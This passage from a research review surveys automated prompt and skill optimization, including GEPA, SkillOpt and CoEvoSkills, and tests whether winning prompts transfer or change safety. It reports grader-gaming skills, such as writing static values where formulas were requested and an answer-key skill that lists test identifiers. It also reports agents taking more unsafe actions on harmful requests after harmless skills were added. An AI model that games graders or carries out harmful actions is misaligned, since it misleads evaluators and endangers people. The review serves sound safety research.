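GEPA breeds new prompts from those that score best on at least one item, rather than from the best prompt overall, and it favors prompts that lead on more items. This is the "Pareto" in its full name, Genetic-Pareto. The made-up scores below show the effect.

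| Candidate | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| Y | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

GEPA will pick X as the next parent a third of the time and Y two thirds of the time. It will never pick Z, because Z is not the best on any item. But GEPA uses a different rule to choose which prompt to return, and if the search stopped here, it would return Z. Because a prompt can become a parent by being the best on a single item, text that helps with only that item can stay in the pool and pass to later versions.

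On six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini from 53.0 to 65.2 and that of Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, from 45.2 to 54.9. The benchmarks included mathematics, instruction following and questions whose answers require several documents. GEPA can also merge two candidates with a common ancestor by taking, for each prompt in the system, the version from the better line. Merging raised GPT-4.1 mini's average further, to 66.4, but lowered Qwen3 8B's to 52.4. On the instruction-following benchmark, IFBench, Qwen3 8B's merged winner scored 28.2 on the test items, compared with 36.9 for the starting prompt, so a winner can be worse than the text it replaced even on the trait the search was measuring.

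### How much the search itself contributes

Winning prompts should show the effects of a clever rule for keeping candidates if that rule produces most of the gain, or resemble what the rewriting model tends to write if the model does. Several papers have examined the components of optimizers separately, though to save money rather than to find out which one produces the gain.

Agrawal and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which prompts to rewrite, using Qwen3 8B on four tasks and leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. Always rewriting the top scorer gained 6.1 points over the starting prompt, keeping the top four gained 5.1, and GEPA's own rule gained 12.4. But *GEPA-Curator* (2026), which used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 5 to rewrite prompts, found that GEPA's rule made little difference and dropped it.

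Stronger rewriting models may explain the disagreement. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Naive Prompt Optimization*, tested a method that keeps no pool of prompts. A "teacher" model repeatedly revises a single prompt after reading the records of recent runs. This method matched or beat GEPA with fewer runs, and its advantage grew with the strength of the teacher. Chang and Chen conclude that good reasoning by the teacher can partly substitute for elaborate search. The method doesn't test rewriting without the benchmark, because the teacher sees how the runs went. In terms of the Price equation, it moves the benchmark's influence from selection to transmission.

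Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, instead removed the model's access to failures and earlier prompts. In his control method, the model writes each prompt from randomly chosen examples, and the search scores it and keeps the best so far. On the six GEPA benchmarks, this matched GEPA's average with GPT-4.1 mini (both scored 61.1, in a single trial), needed 55% fewer runs and cost 32% less. Results varied by task. GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA, where answers require several documents, while the simple method did better on instruction following and privacy.

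Chen also tested StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts, with the training switched off. Accuracy on classification tasks changed by less than half a point. But the training did improve scores by 2.3 points on open-ended generation and by 1.8 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

So a developer can apparently remove either the pool or the feedback and still get a similar score on many tasks. But two methods with similar scores may produce prompts with quite different side effects. Chen's control would be a good place to look for selection pressure, because the same unchanged model writes every candidate from scratch and none inherits anything from an earlier winner. Chen compared accuracy and cost, but an experimenter could also measure refusals for every candidate and check whether the high scorers differed.

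### Searching for irrelevant text that wins

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, asked whether text with no apparent connection to a task can win a prompt search. They had Qwen3.5-27B write 24 system prompts that mentioned neither the subject of the test nor general advice such as checking the answer. A filter rejected any candidate that contained a forbidden word, such as "number", "calculate" or "proof" for mathematics.

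The program scored the candidates, returned the top five to the LLM to produce 24 new ones, and repeated this for three rounds. Each round used fresh questions plus a sample of earlier ones, so a prompt couldn't stay in the search by doing well on only one batch. The winner was the prompt that scored best on separate validation questions, and the reported scores come from test questions that the search never used.

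In one winning prompt for GSM8K, the model is an archivist who feeds a scroll into a fire until one symbol survives. Another, for a different model, is about the single echo of a bell in a canyon. The table shows the average accuracy over seven benchmarks for prompts like these, for PromptWizard (an ordinary prompt optimizer), and for the best of seven general-purpose instructions such as "think step by step".

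| Model | Best general instruction | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

The irrelevant prompts were competitive in every comparison and clearly ahead on the largest model. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a prompt describes the task well.

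But the prompts may be more relevant than they look. The winner for GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, describes four figures marked A to D. Three cast broken shadows, and the model must give the letter of the one whose shadow is solid. The vocabulary has nothing to do with science, but the prompt still describes ruling out three wrong answers. Batorski and colleagues found that the prompts were about as far in meaning from the task descriptions as random text was, but their numerical measure of similarity could easily miss this kind of shared structure.

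Many of the winning prompts also include an instruction to be brief, and all of them require a final line with the answer. With the prompt "think step by step", Qwen3.5-27B solved only 33% of MATH500, which is very low for a model of its strength. Some of its failures may have been unfinished or badly formatted answers rather than mathematical errors. If so, the archivist and bell prompts won partly because they got the model to finish its answers or format them correctly.

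A test with gibberish fits this explanation. The researchers reran the search with prompts made mostly of strings like "b9#yk-w3", plus a few plain words such as "No extra text" and the rule about the final line. On GPQA with the largest model, the gibberish prompts scored 55.2%, the readable irrelevant prompts 54.4% and the best general instruction 41.1%, so the gain there didn't come from the story in the readable prompts. But on the smallest model, both the gibberish and the irrelevant prompts scored below the best general instruction.

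The same loop also finds prompts for other goals if the scorer changes. When the scorer rewarded choosing option A, the winning prompt made Qwen3.5-27B pick A on 99.9% of questions from OpenBookQA, a set on elementary science, compared with 89.9% for a direct order to pick the first answer. The loop did badly when the scorer rewarded prime-number answers, reaching 15% with the same model, compared with 66% for a direct order. The scorer measured these behaviors, so they aren't off-target traits. For those goals, the rewriting model also had instructions to hint at the desired behavior, so selection alone doesn't explain these results.

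### Traits of winning prompts

Most winning prompts come from rewrites that change many things at once. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found that an optimizer working on five-section prompts changed an average of 4.3 sections in the first round and 1.3 in later rounds. A first rewrite that broad can easily include changes that don't help but are kept along with those that do (hitchhiking), and few papers include the removal tests that would reveal them.

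**Length.** GEPA's prompts can grow much longer. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), which optimized a coding agent on two successive groups of terminal tasks, the prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. *ESPO* (2026) calls this "prompt bloat" and attributes it to the rewriting step, which tends to add a rule for each failure. ESPO's method analyzes all the errors at once. Its prompts were 47% shorter than GEPA's and averaged 74.7% over seven benchmarks, against 70.9% for GEPA's. *PrefPO*, by Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, also describes the prompts existing optimizers produce as verbose and repetitive.

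Optimizers don't always produce long prompts, though. GEPA's prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, which adds worked examples to its instructions, and Agrawal and colleagues found that better optimizers tended to produce shorter prompts. Batorski and colleagues' irrelevant prompts were about a third as long as PromptWizard's. In *Textual User Taste*, MIPROv2 produced a prompt a third as long as the best handwritten one. Prompts therefore probably grow over the rounds because some rewriting models tend to add text, not because longer prompts score higher. However, these comparisons are between whole methods, and only cutting lines from a long winning prompt would show which lines it needs.

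**Copied examples.** A GEPA prompt for writing search queries includes advice to look for the wider region when a document covers only a small parish, with the example "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". The example looks like a leftover from a training question. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, most of the added lines were named lessons from particular tasks, including details that seemed hardcoded. In GEPA's case, the rewriting model is following the standard request it is given, which is to include domain-specific facts in the instructions.

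Copying from examples can also help. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), a small study that tracked individual edits, found that adding examples and shortening the text were the two most common edits that led to successful prompts. Gains on its development items often shrank on the test items, so some of that success was probably overfitting.

**Personas.** The keepers, archivists and librarians in the irrelevant prompts come from the instructions to the rewriting model. Batorski and colleagues asked it for mysterious, ritual or secretive prompts and suggested figures such as a keeper of lamps or bells. Losing candidates came from the same request, so nothing suggests that the mysterious style raised scores, though a reader who saw only the published winners could easily have concluded that it did.

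There is evidence that a persona helped, but only for one small model on one benchmark. The researchers broke a prompt for Qwen3.5-0.8B into seven components, including a role, a tone of voice and a duty, and tested them on MuSR, a benchmark that includes murder mysteries. They started with the formatting rule alone, which scored close to chance, and added one component at a time, always choosing the one that helped most. The duty, voice and role were all added early and together raised accuracy substantially. Most MuSR scores in the paper are multiples of 2, which suggests a test of about 50 questions, where the standard error of a score is about 7 points.

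**Emphatic commands.** Winning prompts contain many prohibitions. GEPA's query prompt forbids rephrasing the original question, and the librarian prompt for MuSR forbids reading the author's name or the plot summary. In the same removal test, prohibitions were added last and produced the largest final gain. The size of that gain depends partly on the order, because two other components had lowered the score just before. The test covered a ban on irrelevant detail, not the capital letters or threats that people sometimes put in prompts.

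**Format rules** have the clearest connection to the scorer. Giummarra and colleagues examined a GEPA prompt that raised exact matches on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%. It told the model to give exact values rather than decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in the answer key's format, which turned near misses into matches. The model may not have become any better at mathematics. The change helps a program that reads the answers automatically, but it may make no difference to a student reading them. The evidence comes from inspecting the outputs, without a separate test of the format rules. On MuSR, a format rule alone had almost no effect.

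**Unreadable strings.** RLPrompt picks tokens for their effect on the score without requiring grammatical text, so its gibberish is at least partly a product of selection. Batorski and colleagues asked for gibberish, so theirs is not. Their result shows that nonsense needn't lower a score, which means a search that doesn't check readability may leave it in. Readable text still worked better for precise goals. When the goal was to make Qwen3.5-27B choose option A on GPQA, a gibberish prompt succeeded 57% of the time, compared with almost 100% for a readable one.

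The same trait can also help on one task and hurt on another. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyzed about 20,000 results from real optimization runs and found that the association between a kind of edit and accuracy varied across groups of tasks. The analysis is observational, so it can't separate an edit's effect from the effects of other changes made alongside it.

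Text that looks irrelevant to the task may still affect accuracy. As a stress test, Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA with the score reversed, so that it searched for additions that lowered accuracy without contradicting the task. The winning addition included the statements that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems, with five attempts at each, fell from 76% to 10%. The model had started ending most replies with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. If a developer deletes a line and the score doesn't change, this shows only that the line is harmless on the items tested.

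### What the papers measured besides the score

Drchal (2026) writes in *Object Aligner* that "no search can optimize for quality its reward cannot see". A search can still change qualities that its reward doesn't measure, and only a separate measurement will reveal the change. The table lists the other measurements these papers report.

| Paper | Measurements besides task score |
|---|---|
| *GEPA* | Cost, prompt length, gap between validation and test scores, results on a second model |
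| *Spurious Prompts* | Prompt length, similarity to the task description, results on other tasks and models |
| *Naive Prompt Optimization* | Number of runs, results on other models |
| *Simplicity Goes Far* | Number of runs, tokens, dollars |
| *Lineage Is Memory* | Tokens, and the share spent on scoring and on rewriting |
| *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* | Sections edited, and items that changed from right to wrong or back |

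None of these measurements covers refusals or tone, so they can't show that either stayed the same. Batorski and colleagues list the use of irrelevant prompts to get around a model's safety training as an open question.

One of GEPA's six benchmarks, PUPA, rewards a kind of safety. The system has to get help from an outside model without passing on a user's private details. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the PUPA score from 78.6 to 94.5. This suggests that prompt search can improve privacy when the score includes it, though the gain could have come from other parts of the score.

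*Textual User Taste* is a typical example. Its seven prompt versions differed in tone and safety guidance, but none of the judges' three grades covered either. If a version with weaker safety guidance had scored highest, the grades would not have revealed the problem. The developers did protect the safety instructions from deletion when they used a program to shorten prompts, and they made deployment depend on a broader evaluation.

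*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) is a rare case in which researchers measured an unscored behavior before and after a search. They used GEPA to make Qwen3-8B better at tic-tac-toe. Its rating rose, but its play became much more repetitive. In 200 games against a simple rule-based opponent, the model played 96 different complete sequences of moves before the search and 6 with the optimized prompt.

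This could well be correlated change, because a player who always makes the strongest move will often repeat the same game. It could also come from the rewriting model, which might write a fixed plan into any prompt it rewrites, whether or not that prompt wins. The researchers compared the starting prompt with the final one. To tell the two explanations apart, they would also have to count the different games played under GEPA's rejected prompts.

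## Retests of winning prompts on other tasks and other models

A prompt may win because it suits the particular test items, model or harness that the developer used. A harness is the agent software that runs a model in a loop, gives it tools and loads its skills. Retesting the prompt with different items, a different model or a different harness shows how much of its advantage remains. Most of the evidence comes from 2026 and concerns skills rather than short prompts.

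### SkillOpt's search and its 52 comparisons

*SkillOpt* improves a single skill file for a fixed model. It divides a benchmark into training tasks, a selection set and a test set, and the search uses only the first two.

1. The model attempts a batch of training tasks, usually 40, with the current skill.
2. A second LLM reads the records of these runs, with successes and failures in separate groups, and proposes passages to add, delete or replace.
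3. It merges and ranks the proposals, and SkillOpt applies at most four of them. The cap falls to two as the search goes on.
4. The model attempts the selection set with the new version. SkillOpt keeps this version only if it beats the current one.
5. The second LLM sees the rejected edits in later steps, so that it can avoid proposing them again.

The cap should reduce hitchhiking, because fewer lines change at once than in a full rewrite, but it can't prevent it entirely, because up to four edits still go through the selection test together. Removing the cap lowered test scores by 1.8 to 4.0 points on the three benchmarks where the researchers tried it.

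The SkillOpt paper compares SkillOpt with having no skill, with skills written by a person or by an LLM in one attempt, and with four other optimizers, including GEPA. The tests covered seven models on six benchmarks in ordinary chat, plus GPT-5.5 on five of those benchmarks in each of two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. SkillOpt came first or tied for first in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and setting. Some of its leads were tiny (0.1 points over GEPA in one case), but its gains over no skill were often large. For example, GPT-5.5's average in chat rose from 58.8% to 82.3%.

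These scores come from test items that were not used in training, so most of the gain can't be chance fit to the training tasks. It may still be specific to the benchmark. On LiveMathematicianBench, a set of multiple-choice questions in advanced mathematics, a single accepted update raised GPT-5.5's score from 37.6% to 66.9%. The rule that the researchers quote from the final skill is to choose the strongest statement that the model can justify over weaker statements that are also true. This should help with any question built the same way, but might help little with mathematics in another form.

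### Moving a finished skill

The researchers also tested finished skills on other models and other agent software without further optimization. Every transferred skill scored higher than the no-skill baseline. The table adds the scores of the human-written skills from the main comparison, because a developer choosing a skill needs to know whether the winner is still the better choice.

| Benchmark | Made with → used with | No skill | Transferred skill | Human-written skill |
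|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4-mini | 36.1 | 45.5 | 42.9 |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4-nano | 23.5 | 26.5 | 41.8 |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4-mini | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.8 |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2 | 28.8 | 16.8 |
| Spreadsheets | Codex → Claude Code | 22.1 | 81.8 | 37.1 |
| Spreadsheets | Claude Code → Codex | 27.5 | 71.1 | 50.7 |
| Mathematics | Codex → Claude Code | 40.8 | 42.4 | 44.0 |
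| Mathematics | Claude Code → Codex | 35.2 | 48.0 | 48.8 |

The transferred skill beat the human-written one in only four of the eight cases. Skills that SkillOpt optimized for the model and software in use had beaten the human-written ones every time, so part of their advantage was specific to that setting. Only one transfer was to a different benchmark. A skill optimized on OlympiadBench raised scores on Omni-MATH, another set of competition problems, by 1.3 to 3.7 points for three models.

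Some of the 59.7-point gain on spreadsheets in Claude Code, which looks like the best evidence of a general skill, may come from a quirk of the grader. SpreadsheetBench's grader reads the values in the cells. During its search, SkillOpt added a rule to "write evaluated static values across the full requested target range", even when the request mentions formulas. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) explains why such a rule can raise scores. In its setup, the grader recalculates any formulas in the workbook but can't handle some kinds of reference or several newer Excel functions, so it marks a correct formula that uses them as wrong but accepts the same result entered as a plain number.

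A person who asked for a formula probably wants the cell to update when the data change, and a fixed number won't do that. The rule would still raise the score on new spreadsheets, with new models and in new agent software, as long as the grader stayed the same. SkillOpt's low baseline may also reflect the test setup more than poor spreadsheet work. GPT-5.5 passed only 27.5% of its spreadsheet tasks in Codex without a skill. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini passed 65.8% in Codex in Tank and Nama's version, which leaves out formatting tasks and some that the grader can't handle. Deleting the rule from the finished skill and rerunning the test would show how much of the gain depends on it.

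### Skills that six other models could use

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, report larger and more uniform transfer between models. In their method, one LLM writes a skill and uses it to do the task. A second LLM, which sees the task and the output but not the skill, writes its own tests and explains any failures. When the output passes these tests, the program runs the benchmark's hidden test and tells the first LLM only whether the skill passed. The first LLM gets up to five such attempts, and the program keeps the best version.

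On 85 tasks from the benchmark SkillsBench, skills that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed raised its pass rate from 30.6% to 71.1%, compared with 53.5% for human-written skills. Six other models then used the skills from Opus.

| Model | No skill | With Opus's skills | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6 | 65.0 | +35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 63.1 | +43.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.4 | 54.5 | +44.1 |
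| Qwen3 Coder | 8.4 | 50.8 | +42.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.0 | 48.8 | +35.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4.9 | 43.1 | +38.2 |

The models ran in three kinds of agent software, so the skills don't depend on Opus or on Claude Code. GPT-5.2 scored somewhat higher (69.8%) with skills it had developed itself.

But each skill was retested on the same task it was developed for. The method selects a separate skill for each task using that task's hidden test, which also produces the reported score. A skill that simply contained the solution to its task would transfer to all six models and be useless for anything else. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a skill like this from a different experiment, in which agents wrote their own skills before attempting a task. The skill for repairing a web page named the faulty components and listed every identifier that the test would check. Claude Code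 passed every time with it and never with the human-written skill. The paper calls it an answer key, and its rules for human-written skills forbid that kind of detail. Testing each of Opus's skills on a second task of the same kind would show how much of the 35 to 44 points comes from reusable guidance.

### Improvements on one task that hurt another

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested each model on different tasks, using five handwritten prompts and two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One set of tasks required data in JSON, a strict machine-readable format, and another required answers from supplied documents, with citations. Each set had 30 cases, and each model answered each case once per prompt. The table shows how many cases passed.

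| Prompt | Qwen: data | Qwen: citations | Llama: data | Llama: citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 26 | 0 | 19 |
| Baseline plus a short reminder to follow instructions | 4 | 24 | 0 | 19 |
| Baseline plus generic rules | 22 | 9 | 2 | 22 |
| Full "improved" system prompt | 30 | 16 | 28 | 16 |
| General guidance written to respect the task's own rules | 25 | 21 | 29 | 16 |

Nobody selected among these prompts, but the table shows that a developer who tested only data extraction would have shipped the full system prompt for Qwen and the general guidance for Llama. Each of these winners passes 16 citation cases, below the pool averages of 19.2 for Qwen and 18.4 for Llama.

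This is weak evidence of a general tendency, because both pools contain the same five prompts and Llama's shortfall is only 2.4 cases. Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 under the generic rules is too large to attribute to sampling error, though many of the cases are variants generated from templates. The citation test also checks only for citation marks and expected words, so a lower score doesn't prove that the answers were less faithful to the documents.

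Public skills can do similar damage. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched two skill-sharing sites for up to five close matches to each skill in two benchmarks. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same task with different skills or with none, and looked for pairs of runs in which the agent failed with one skill but passed without it or with another. An agent that passes a task 70% of the time, with or without any skill, will produce such a pair 21% of the time by luck (0.3 × 0.7). The researchers therefore read the run records and kept only the failures they could trace to the skill. This left 125 failures, 38 on tasks the agent passed with no skill and 87 on tasks it passed with another skill.

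Only 2 of the 125 failures came from using a skill for the wrong kind of task. In 82 cases, a relevant skill led the agent to get a required element wrong or leave it out. One task required net exports as a percentage of GDP, but the agent gave the plain ratio, which was 100 times too small. Agents often treated a skill's examples and default settings as requirements of the task. Prompt optimizers tend to copy details from their training examples, so the winning prompts may cause the same kind of error on a new task, though Dong and colleagues didn't study optimized skills.

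They also found 182 cases in which the agent succeeded but used more tokens and more time, with at least one more than doubling. The most common reason, in 67 cases, was excessive checking. A benchmark that records only pass or fail would count all of these cases as passes. The researchers searched for failures and used only one model and one agent program, so their counts don't measure how often skills do harm.

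### How often skills help

SkillsBench is better suited to that question. Its current version, by Li and colleagues, tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, running each task three times with human-written skills and three times without. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5% with skills, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The average fell on 13 tasks. The largest fall was 7.4 points, equal to 4 of the 54 runs each task had with skills, so some of these falls are probably chance. In the cases the researchers examined, the skill often prescribed a heavy procedure where a simpler one would have worked.

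The same skills raised Claude Opus 4.7's score by 18.2 points in Claude Code and by 11.1 points in OpenHands, an open-source alternative.

These averages are optimistic. Li and colleagues took their skills from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so their benchmark can't show how often a skill does nothing. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), which covers software engineering, found that 92 of 98 skills had no detectable effect, four helped and two did harm. One of the harmful skills, a guide to a kind of concurrent programming, lowered the pass rate from 83.2% to 66.2%. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) adds that nearly all the evidence comes from agents that received the right skill for each task, whereas users' agents have to choose from whatever is installed.

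An average gain also hides the tasks that a skill makes agents fail. Tank and Nama compared runs with and without skills for 18 combinations of skill library, model and benchmark. Adding skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures. Each agent attempted each task only once, so some of the changes in both directions are due to chance.

Their study also comes close to testing selection by score. Three programs wrote the skills from the same list of past failures. The first kept a skill only if a test run improved with it, while the other two never measured whether a skill worked.

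| How the program checked its skills | Failures fixed | Successes broken |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs with and without the skill | 192 | 104 |
| Check of the file's structure only | 177 | 116 |
| Self-critique against a checklist | 184 | 104 |

Choosing by measured improvement didn't prevent broken tasks or make them more common. The programs differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, and it covers only task success.

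Some of the breakage came from skills the agent never opened. Tank and Nama attribute 14 of 81 failures on one benchmark to a skill's short description, which is always in the agent's input. A skill chosen for one kind of task can therefore affect other tasks on which nobody tested it.

### What a held-out set can detect

Suppose the shoe shop's winning prompt scores 9 points above the old one. Of these, 3 points come from better replies, 4 come from listing every possible refund amount, which the script wrongly accepts, and 2 come from luck with the 40 messages. On a held-out set of new messages from the same shop, the luck averages out and the expected lead falls to 7 points. The script still accepts the lists, so 4 of those 7 points are undeserved. If the prompt also makes the assistant more likely to give out addresses, neither score will change, because nobody asks for one in either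 set of messages.

Other retests have different blind spots.

| Retest | Detects luck with the items? | Detects a scorer flaw? | Detects a change in an unscored trait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items, same scorer | Yes | No | No |
| New model or agent software, same items and scorer | No | No | No |
| New benchmark with a different scorer | Yes | Usually | Only if the new scorer covers it |
| Direct measurement of the trait | No | No | Yes |

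The first row describes most of *SkillOpt*'s main results, and the second describes the transfer test by Zhang and colleagues. *SkillOpt* switched the software from Codex to Claude Code but kept the same grader, so the rule about fixed numbers could pass both kinds of test.

### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set gives an unbiased estimate the first time it is used. If the developer sees a disappointing result, revises the prompt and tests again on the same set, the set starts to influence which prompt ships, and the winner's curse returns. With 200 items and a true accuracy of 70%, as in the earlier example, the highest-scoring of 10 equally good prompts will on average score 5 points above its true accuracy, and the highest-scoring of 100 will score 8 points above, if their errors are independent.

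*SkillOpt* guards against this by reporting scores from a separate test set, but repeated use can make that set less reliable too. The paper reports test scores for many settings of its method, and GPT-5.5's headline scores on three benchmarks equal the best of those obtained with the standard data split.

| Benchmark | Headline score | Score with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 87.3 | 87.1 |
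| SpreadsheetBench | 80.7 | 77.5 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 66.9 | 61.3 |

The test set is still sound if the researchers picked the settings using the selection set, but if they picked them by test score, the headline figures are slightly too high. This matters little for their main claim, because the default settings would also have beaten every competing method on all three. When methods score closer together, differences of 3 to 6 points could change which one comes out ahead.

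Replacing the items restores a held-out set but makes old and new scores hard to compare. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the current SkillsBench shares 79 of its 87 tasks with an earlier 86-task version, and some of the shared tasks have changed. So the 71.1% that Zhang and colleagues report can't be compared directly with the 50.5% in the current version.

### Which gains look general

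The gains that look most general come from skills that supply a procedure the model didn't reliably use. One SkillsBench task asks for the river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents improvised a statistical method and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method, the pass rate rose to 68.5% across the 18 combinations of model and software. That method would be correct however the task was graded. The skill's author wrote it independently of the task, and people chose it for its quality rather than by a search over scores. For skills chosen by such a search, the evidence of transfer is good across models and agent software, weaker across benchmarks, and mixed when the alternative is a competent human-written skill.

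A gain that survives new items and models is probably not luck but an effect of the skill on how the model works. That makes correlated change more plausible, because such a skill may also affect refusals. The retests don't show whether it does. SkillOpt, Zhang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all scored success at ordinary tasks. Commey's instruction-following tests include some refusals, but the published totals combine them with format checks.

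Even a safety test of a prompt with its original model might not hold for another model. How readily a model refuses depends partly on its training, so a line such as "settle every request in a single reply" could weaken one model's refusals but not another's. A developer who adopts a skill because it transfers well would need to measure refusals again on the model that will use it.

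## Experiments that select on harmless tasks and then measure safety

A developer can improve a skill using only harmless tasks and then test the agent on harmful requests. If the agent carries out more of them than it did with the original skill, an off-target trait has changed. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who developed CoEvoSkills.) They first measured the effect of giving skills to an agent that had none, then the effect of repeatedly revising those skills and keeping the versions that scored better. Only the second measurement involves choosing by score.

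### Adding harmless skills

The five models were Qwen3-30B, gpt-oss-20B, Mistral-24B, Nemotron-30B and GPT-5.4-nano. They worked on three benchmarks that pair each harmless request with a related harmful one. SafeAgentBench has 150 pairs for a simulated household robot, AgentHarm has 101 pairs involving online tools such as social media accounts, and LPS-Bench has 65 pairs involving computer work such as editing files and changing system settings.

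The skills came from successful runs on other harmless tasks. An LLM turned the record of each run into a procedure of two to six steps, with placeholders instead of the original names and values. For each new request, harmless or harmful, a search program picked the three skills closest to it in meaning and added them to the model's input. The system message and the tools stayed the same.

The main safety measure was the unsafe action rate, the share of runs on harmful requests in which the agent took at least one action that broke the safety rules. A program decided the clear cases, for example by checking which tools the agent had called. An LLM judge decided the rest, without seeing the skills or knowing whether the agent had any.

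With skills, average accuracy on the harmless requests rose by 10.3 percentage points. The average unsafe action rate also rose by 10.3 points, from 43.1% to 53.4%, and it rose for every model on every benchmark. In one example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a cellphone. With skills, it recognized the danger but put the phone in and turned on the microwave.

For one model, apparently Qwen3-30B because the totals match, the researchers compared runs with and without skills on each of the 316 harmful requests. Skills turned 50 safe runs unsafe and 11 unsafe runs safe. Random variation would produce roughly equal numbers of each, so this is strong evidence of a real effect. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent broke a safety rule but never finished the harmful task. Many safety tests would miss these cases because they report only the attack success rate, the share of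 harmful requests that the agent completes. That rate rose by 6.1 points on average.

The two figures of 10.3 match by coincidence. On LPS-Bench, skills raised Nemotron's accuracy by 23.7 points and its unsafe action rate by 1.2, while Mistral's accuracy rose by 1.5 points and its unsafe action rate by 16.4. Across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between the two increases is about −0.6, so the unsafe action rate tended to rise least where accuracy rose most. This compares different models and benchmarks rather than rival skills for one model, so it can't show whether selecting skills by accuracy would make a model more or less safe. But it is evidence against the idea that text is dangerous in proportion to its usefulness.

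Skills that experts wrote without using agent runs also made the agents less safe. They raised accuracy by 8.7 points and the unsafe action rate by 12.7 points. Nobody chose these skills for their scores, so a harmless skill can weaken safety even without selection.

### A hundred rounds of revision

In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues revised each model's skills for 100 rounds, separately for SafeAgentBench and AgentHarm. In each round the model attempted harmless tasks, and GPT-5.4-nano read the feedback and proposed changes. The program accepted a change only if it raised the average score on harmless validation tasks by at least 0.01 and didn't lower the share of tasks completed in full. Every 10 rounds the researchers also ran the harmful requests, but only to measure safety. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), by contrast, agents also learned from malicious tasks.

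After 100 rounds, average accuracy had risen by another 9.6 points, the unsafe action rate by 4.9 and the attack success rate by 5.4. The unsafe action rate ended higher than it started in all ten runs. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, ten rises in ten independent runs would happen about once in a thousand tries. The true odds are somewhat less extreme because the runs shared an editor and many requests, so they were not fully independent.

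On these two benchmarks, adding skills had raised accuracy by 9.1 points and the unsafe action rate by 10.9 points. Revising the skills raised accuracy by about the same amount again, but raised the unsafe action rate by less than half as much as adding them had. If the revision loop started from the skills used in the first experiment, about two thirds of the total rise in the unsafe action rate came before any revision.

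### Which text makes the difference

To find out what about the skills mattered, the researchers replaced them with other text. The table gives the unsafe action rate, averaged over the five models.

| Text added to the input | SafeAgentBench | AgentHarm | LPS-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 24.7 | 49.5 | 43.1 |
| Unrelated description of the same length | 54.8 | 20.5 | 42.1 | 39.1 |
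| Random skills from the same collection | 63.5 | 18.6 | 48.0 | 43.4 |
| Skills that match the request | 70.9 | 30.9 | 58.5 | 53.4 |

Extra length doesn't explain the result, since unrelated text of the same length left the agents slightly safer than no text at all. Random skills made almost no difference on average, but they raised the rate by 8 points on SafeAgentBench, possibly because a household robot has to find, pick up and place objects in most tasks, so even a random skill is often usable.

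The design probably makes the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. Each harmful request resembles a harmless one, and the skills could come from the same kinds of workflow, so the search program was likely to find a procedure that fit. A shoe shop's skill for looking up deliveries would help a stalker get an address, but it would be little help to someone who wanted a virus.

For Qwen3-30B, the researchers also split each matching skill into a description, which covers its purpose, its inputs and when to use it, and a procedure, which is the numbered steps.

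| Text added for Qwen3-30B | SafeAgentBench | AgentHarm | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 22.8 | 53.8 |
| Description only | 67.3 | 16.8 | 58.5 |
| Procedure only | 78.7 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Whole skill | 86.7 | 30.7 | 66.2 |
| Records of the original runs | 70.7 | 24.8 | 60.0 |

The procedure produced more unsafe actions than the description on all three benchmarks. On LPS-Bench the difference is only about four requests, so the evidence is stronger for the other two. The two versions also differ in length, which could contribute to the results.

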